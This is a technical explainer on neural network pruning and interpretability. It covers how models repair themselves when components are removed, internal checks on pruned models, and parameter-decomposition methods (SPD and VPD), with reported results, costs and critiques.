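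The final normalisation can repair a logit without any other component changing. It divides the hidden state by a number S that grows with the state's length. Removing a head often shortens the hidden state, so S falls to S′ and everything left is scaled up. If no other component responds, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · original logit − (S/S′) · head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this process offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect in many layers, though they regard the figure as rough. Zeroing one head they examined closely raised S/S′ above 1 on every token where the head had a large effect, while replacing its output with one from other text did so on 91 percent of those tokens. Pruning sets weights to zero,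 so it may cause more of this kind of repair than gentler ways of removing a component.

Repair also varies widely between tokens. When Rushing and Nanda removed single heads on a million tokens of ordinary text, the rest of the network sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed. An average logit could therefore stay steady while the logits at individual tokens rose or fell. Averaging the KL divergence at each token avoids this cancellation because KL divergence is never negative.

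Most of these experiments removed one component or a small group, while ordinary pruning damages every layer, including those that might otherwise repair the damage. But self-repair can also happen when components are only partly damaged. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten name-retrieving heads in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model in four bits, using deliberately crude rounding. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output margin fell by only 0.54, so measuring only the output would have missed about two thirds of the damage to those heads.

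### Checks to run alongside an output measure

The simplest internal check is to run both models on the same text and compare their hidden states at every layer. If the pruned model hasn't been retrained, each coordinate of its hidden state still corresponds to the same coordinate in the dense model's, so we can divide the length of the difference by the length of the dense hidden state. This ratio is more informative here than CKA, which ignores rotations and overall rescaling even though these could disrupt later layers. The ratio can show where the models start to differ, but not whether the difference matters for a particular behaviour.

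If researchers already know the circuit behind a behaviour, they should compare direct logit attributions and attention patterns in the dense and pruned models, then remove the same component from each. Suppose removing an attention head lowers the correct logit by 0.2 in the dense model and 1.5 in the pruned one. Even if both models gave the same answer before the removal, the pruned model depends more on that head, perhaps because pruning removed other heads that could do the same job.

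Anyone reusing an autoencoder across the original and pruned models should check that removing a feature has the same effect in both, after subtracting the effect of inserting the reconstruction alone. Claims that particular features survived pruning also need matches across several seeds.

These checks are easier to interpret alongside a noise control like those described earlier, in which a noisy copy of the dense model has the same output divergence as the pruned model. If the noisy copy's hidden states and attributions change as much as the pruned model's, the internal changes are probably what any disturbance of that size would cause. If the pruned model's change much more, pruning has altered how the model computes its outputs by an unusually large amount for that level of output divergence.

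## Using removable weights to find a network's mechanisms

Researchers can check whether pruning has broken a circuit only if they already know the circuit, and for most behaviours the circuit is unknown. Pruning can also help find circuits, but only if the mask can change from one input to the next.

A single mask for all inputs, like the one used to measure prunability, has to keep every weight that any common input depends on. Suppose a network has 100 skills, each relying on a different 1 percent of its weights. Few weights can be removed without ruining some skill, so nearly all of them seem necessary, even though any one input uses only 1 percent of them.

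In per-input removal, a part of the weights is unused on an input if removing it leaves the output for that input unchanged. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere turns the input (1, 0) into (2, 0) and the input (0, 1) into (0, 3). The 3 is unused on the first input and the 2 is unused on the second, but a single mask used for both inputs can't remove either weight without changing one of the outputs.

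### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

In a real network, a mechanism may be spread over thousands of weights, each of which also serves other mechanisms. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, therefore remove learned pieces of a matrix instead of individual weights. Their method, SPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece u_c v_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix. Applying it to an input takes the input's dot product with v_c and multiplies u_c by the result. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the pieces can overlap.

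Each piece also has a causal importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1 on each input x. An importance of 0 means that any amount of the piece can go without changing the output, and 1 means that none of it can. Testing every piece on every input would take far too long, so small neural networks learn to predict the importances. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the dense network on an input and record its output.
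2. Predict the importance of every piece on that input.
3. Draw a random number r_c between 0 and 1 for each piece and compute its mask, m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c.
4. Rebuild each matrix as Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ, run the network again and measure how much the output changed, using KL divergence for a language model.
5. Adjust the pieces and the importance networks to reduce the total loss.

In the 2 × 2 example, the pieces are the diagonal entries, 2 and 3. On the input (1, 0), their importances should be 1 and 0. If the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.6, the masks are 1 and 0.6. The rebuilt matrix then has 2 and 1.8 on its diagonal, and the output is still (2, 0). If the importance network wrongly gave the first piece an importance of 0.2, its mask would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. The output would fall to (0.88, 0), and the loss would rise.

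The total loss is

L = L_faithful + β₁ L_output + β₂ L_layer + β₃ Σ_c |g_c(x)|^p

L_faithful is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces. L_output is the change in output when every matrix is masked at once, and L_layer is the change when one matrix is masked at a time. The last term penalises importance, because otherwise the importance networks could avoid all error by marking every piece as essential.

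Random partial removal is a stricter test than removing all the unimportant pieces together. If two pieces cancel out, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so SPD has to mark both as important. The stricter test also rules out a useless solution in which each training example has its own made-up piece that reproduces the right output. Random partial removal would leave the pieces for other examples partly switched on, which would make the output wrong.

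Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network compressed five input features into two hidden dimensions. SPD had 20 pieces available and used five, which matched the five columns of the weight matrix almost exactly. Another network used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, and SPD split its input matrix into 100 pieces, one per function. It split the output matrix into 50 pieces that were nearly all active on every input, which the researchers interpret as a single mechanism. Results for networks with two or three such layers varied with the random seed.

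SPD was partly inspired by the theory behind the local learning coefficient, but it looks for directions that are free to vary on particular inputs rather than across all the data. It also requires that these directions remain free to vary all the way down to zero. This makes SPD a closer match to pruning than a measurement of the immediate neighbourhood is.

### Searching for the most damaging removals

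Random masks can miss harmful combinations. Suppose SPD marks 200 pieces as unimportant on some input, and half of them add 0.05 to a logit while the other half subtract 0.05. Random masks usually remove similar amounts from both halves, so they typically shift the logit by about 0.2, but a mask that keeps all the positive pieces and removes all the negative ones shifts it by 5.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) search for such combinations. Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), keeps the random masks but adds a second set whose values of r_c come from gradient ascent on the output loss. The search can only affect pieces to which the importance network assigns an importance below 1, since a piece with importance 1 always has a mask of 1. A decomposition trained without this search had a higher loss, especially when the unimportant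 pieces were almost completely removed.

VPD also switches to one large network that predicts all the importances together, using activations from every layer. In addition, VPD has a penalty, motivated by description length, that is larger for one piece that is important half the time than for two pieces that are each important a quarter of the time. This encourages the method to separate unrelated computations that happen to fit in one piece.

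### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

The researchers trained a four-layer language model and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of its 67 million weights. They allowed the decomposition up to 38,912 pieces, and it used 9,972. On average, a token needed 205 of the pieces in use, or 2.1 percent.

| Version of the model | Loss on held-out text (nats per token) |
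|---|---|
| Dense | 2.71 |
| All pieces kept | 2.72 |
| Random amounts of the unimportant pieces removed | 2.84 |
| All unimportant pieces removed | 2.94 |

The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 percent of its training, so the 205 pieces leave out a good deal of what it learned later, even though the increases look small.

Adversarial removal did far more damage than random removal, which gave a KL divergence from the dense model of about 0.24 nats per token. The table shows how the divergence under adversarial removal grew as the search for harmful masks took more steps.

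| Search steps | KL divergence (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would be at most 10.8 nats from the dense model, so the last two results are much worse than uniform guessing. The search also had to use the same values of r_c for all 128 passages in the test, so masks tailored to one passage are unlikely to explain the failure. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like.

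Even so, the adversarial test exposes problems that a gentler one misses. After "< u , v", the model gives a closing angled bracket a probability of 0.547. The researchers searched for the smallest set of pieces that still predicted the bracket with everything else removed, and found 14. Those 14 failed completely under adversarial removal. A search that included adversarial removal kept 162 pieces for the same prediction one word earlier, after "u". In a forum post, *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the developers argue that this casts doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, which don't use an adversary. One example can't establish that, but it is a good reason to retest small circuits found by removing everything else at once.

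The pieces can also show computations that pruning whole heads would break up. One query piece and one key piece, both spread over several attention heads, account for much of the second layer's attention to recent tokens. Removing their interaction eliminated that attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a wider, sparsely active network trained to imitate an MLP layer, in the hope that its features will be easier to interpret than the original neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders using an intruder test. A language model saw several passages on which a VPD piece or transcoder feature was active, plus one on which it wasn't, and had to pick out the odd one. VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, but much lower when they included them.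 They defend the cutoff by arguing that such weak importances barely affect the outputs.

VPD also reproduced the model's predictions better than ordinary transcoders with the same number of active parts. Much of this advantage came from its training objective, because VPD learns to match the final output, while ordinary transcoders learn to match each layer's activations. Transcoders trained on the final output did better than VPD when tested under their training conditions, raising the loss by 0.23 nats in one test, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. But when the researchers changed whether each transcoder received the original activations or ones already altered by earlier transcoders, the increase reached about 3 nats in some cases. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 nats. VPD keeps the model's own layers and only removes parts of them, so it has less opportunity to learn a substitute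 that works in just one setting.

The number of pieces in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000 (by a slightly different count) when the researchers varied the number available eightfold, whereas transcoders used more features whenever more were available. VPD's pieces were less repeatable across random seeds than the features of ordinary per-layer transcoders. The best-matching pieces had an average cosine similarity of 0.28, or about 0.5 for their reading and writing directions separately, compared with 0.81 for the transcoder features. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many decompositions may be equally valid. If so, a claim about what one piece does needs checking in several decompositions.

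### Editing the model by hand

If a piece carries out one job, changing it should change that job and little else. The researchers chose a piece in the third layer that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons elsewhere. They replaced its writing direction u with −αû, where û is the direction that raises the logit of the letter "o" and α sets the strength. The minus sign is needed because the piece's reading of its input is negative on emoticons. The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

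The researchers compared this hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank change to a weight matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, LoRA did better than the hand edit on both. The researchers acknowledge that they picked this task because the model had a few pieces devoted to it. The edit is decent evidence that they understood this piece, but weak evidence that VPD is a practical way to edit models.

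### The cost of finding the pieces

A prunability score needs only a trained network and a few dozen evaluations, whereas VPD also needs a second network to identify which pieces matter. In this case, the second network's published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as in the language model.

The decomposition used about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of the amount used to train the language model. If computation is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, training the importance network alone took about twice as much computation as training the language model. The repeated masked runs and adversarial searches add to that.

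The importance network can also introduce error. If it is powerful enough, it could select whichever combination of pieces happens to give the right output, whether or not the model uses them. Bushnaq and colleagues say it would be trivial to get almost perfect outputs from the important pieces alone by training for that directly, so they leave this measure out of training and rely on random and adversarial removal. The reliability of the list of 205 pieces therefore depends on how thorough the adversarial search was.

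### Larger models and other data

The developers' *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes parameter decomposition as more or less ready for models that people care about. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, found otherwise when they ran VPD on one matrix in each of three larger models. They compared it with their own method, ASPD, which links each piece of the matrix to a feature in the activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's immediate output.

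| Measure | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD, intruder test (chance is 20%) | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| ASPD, intruder test | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| VPD, precision of edits relative to random edits | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| ASPD, precision of edits relative to random edits | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

Each edit removed the pieces with the most influence on a chosen feature. Its precision was measured by comparing the change in that feature with the change in all others. A value of 1 means the edit was no more precise than removing random pieces, and VPD did no better than 1 in any model.

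Cao and colleagues attribute VPD's weak results to the distance between the matrix and the final output, which gives VPD only an indirect training signal. Adding a local signal raised its intruder scores slightly in all three models, but they stayed close to chance in the two largest. Ignoring weak importances didn't fix this either. The comparison favours ASPD in some ways. The edit test measures changes in activation features, which ASPD trains on, and VPD's developers warn that several of its settings need careful tuning for each new model. A tuned decomposition of a whole large model might do better, but these papers don't include one.

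Importance also depends on the data. A mechanism that isn't needed for the training text will look unused, even if it matters on other text. Too little data causes a different problem. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, encountered it when they applied SPD to GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Two sentences leave most of the model unused, so training can create new computations in the unused pieces instead of describing the original ones. Christensen and Smith reduced this risk by replacing only a random subset of layers at a time. The resulting pieces did seem specific, since suppressing one that was active on "Woods" made "golf" much less likely and had little effect on the basketball sentence.

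If a mechanism operates on every token, the method has no tokens where it is inactive to compare against. VPD would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if all of them were always active, as its developers acknowledge in their post.

### Is a removable piece unused?

Removing weights can make a mechanism look more or less important than it is. If a mechanism has an identical backup, the method has to mark at least one copy as important, even though removing that copy alone wouldn't change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that self-repair can make importance in their sense differ from ordinary causal dependence. Christensen and Smith similarly describe such removals as "not truly causal" because the parts of a model interact.

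A piece can also be necessary even if it does nothing specific to the input. In the bracket example, removing all but one of the circuit's attention output pieces in the last layer only lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining one essentially destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think this piece mainly keeps the activations at their usual size. It resembles the earlier neuron that always outputs about 5. Setting a piece to zero is still a choice, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that working with weights avoids having to choose a replacement value for activations. A test that replaced each piece's contribution with its average might give a different list of important pieces.

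The adversarial test can be too strict as well. The 200 small contributions that cancel out might just be interference between mechanisms that share neurons. An adversary can change the answer by keeping only the positive ones, but it would be odd to conclude that the model was using all 200. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness to require. They suggest requiring enough to cover the removals someone would realistically make when studying or editing the model, so the same piece could count as unused for one purpose but not for another.
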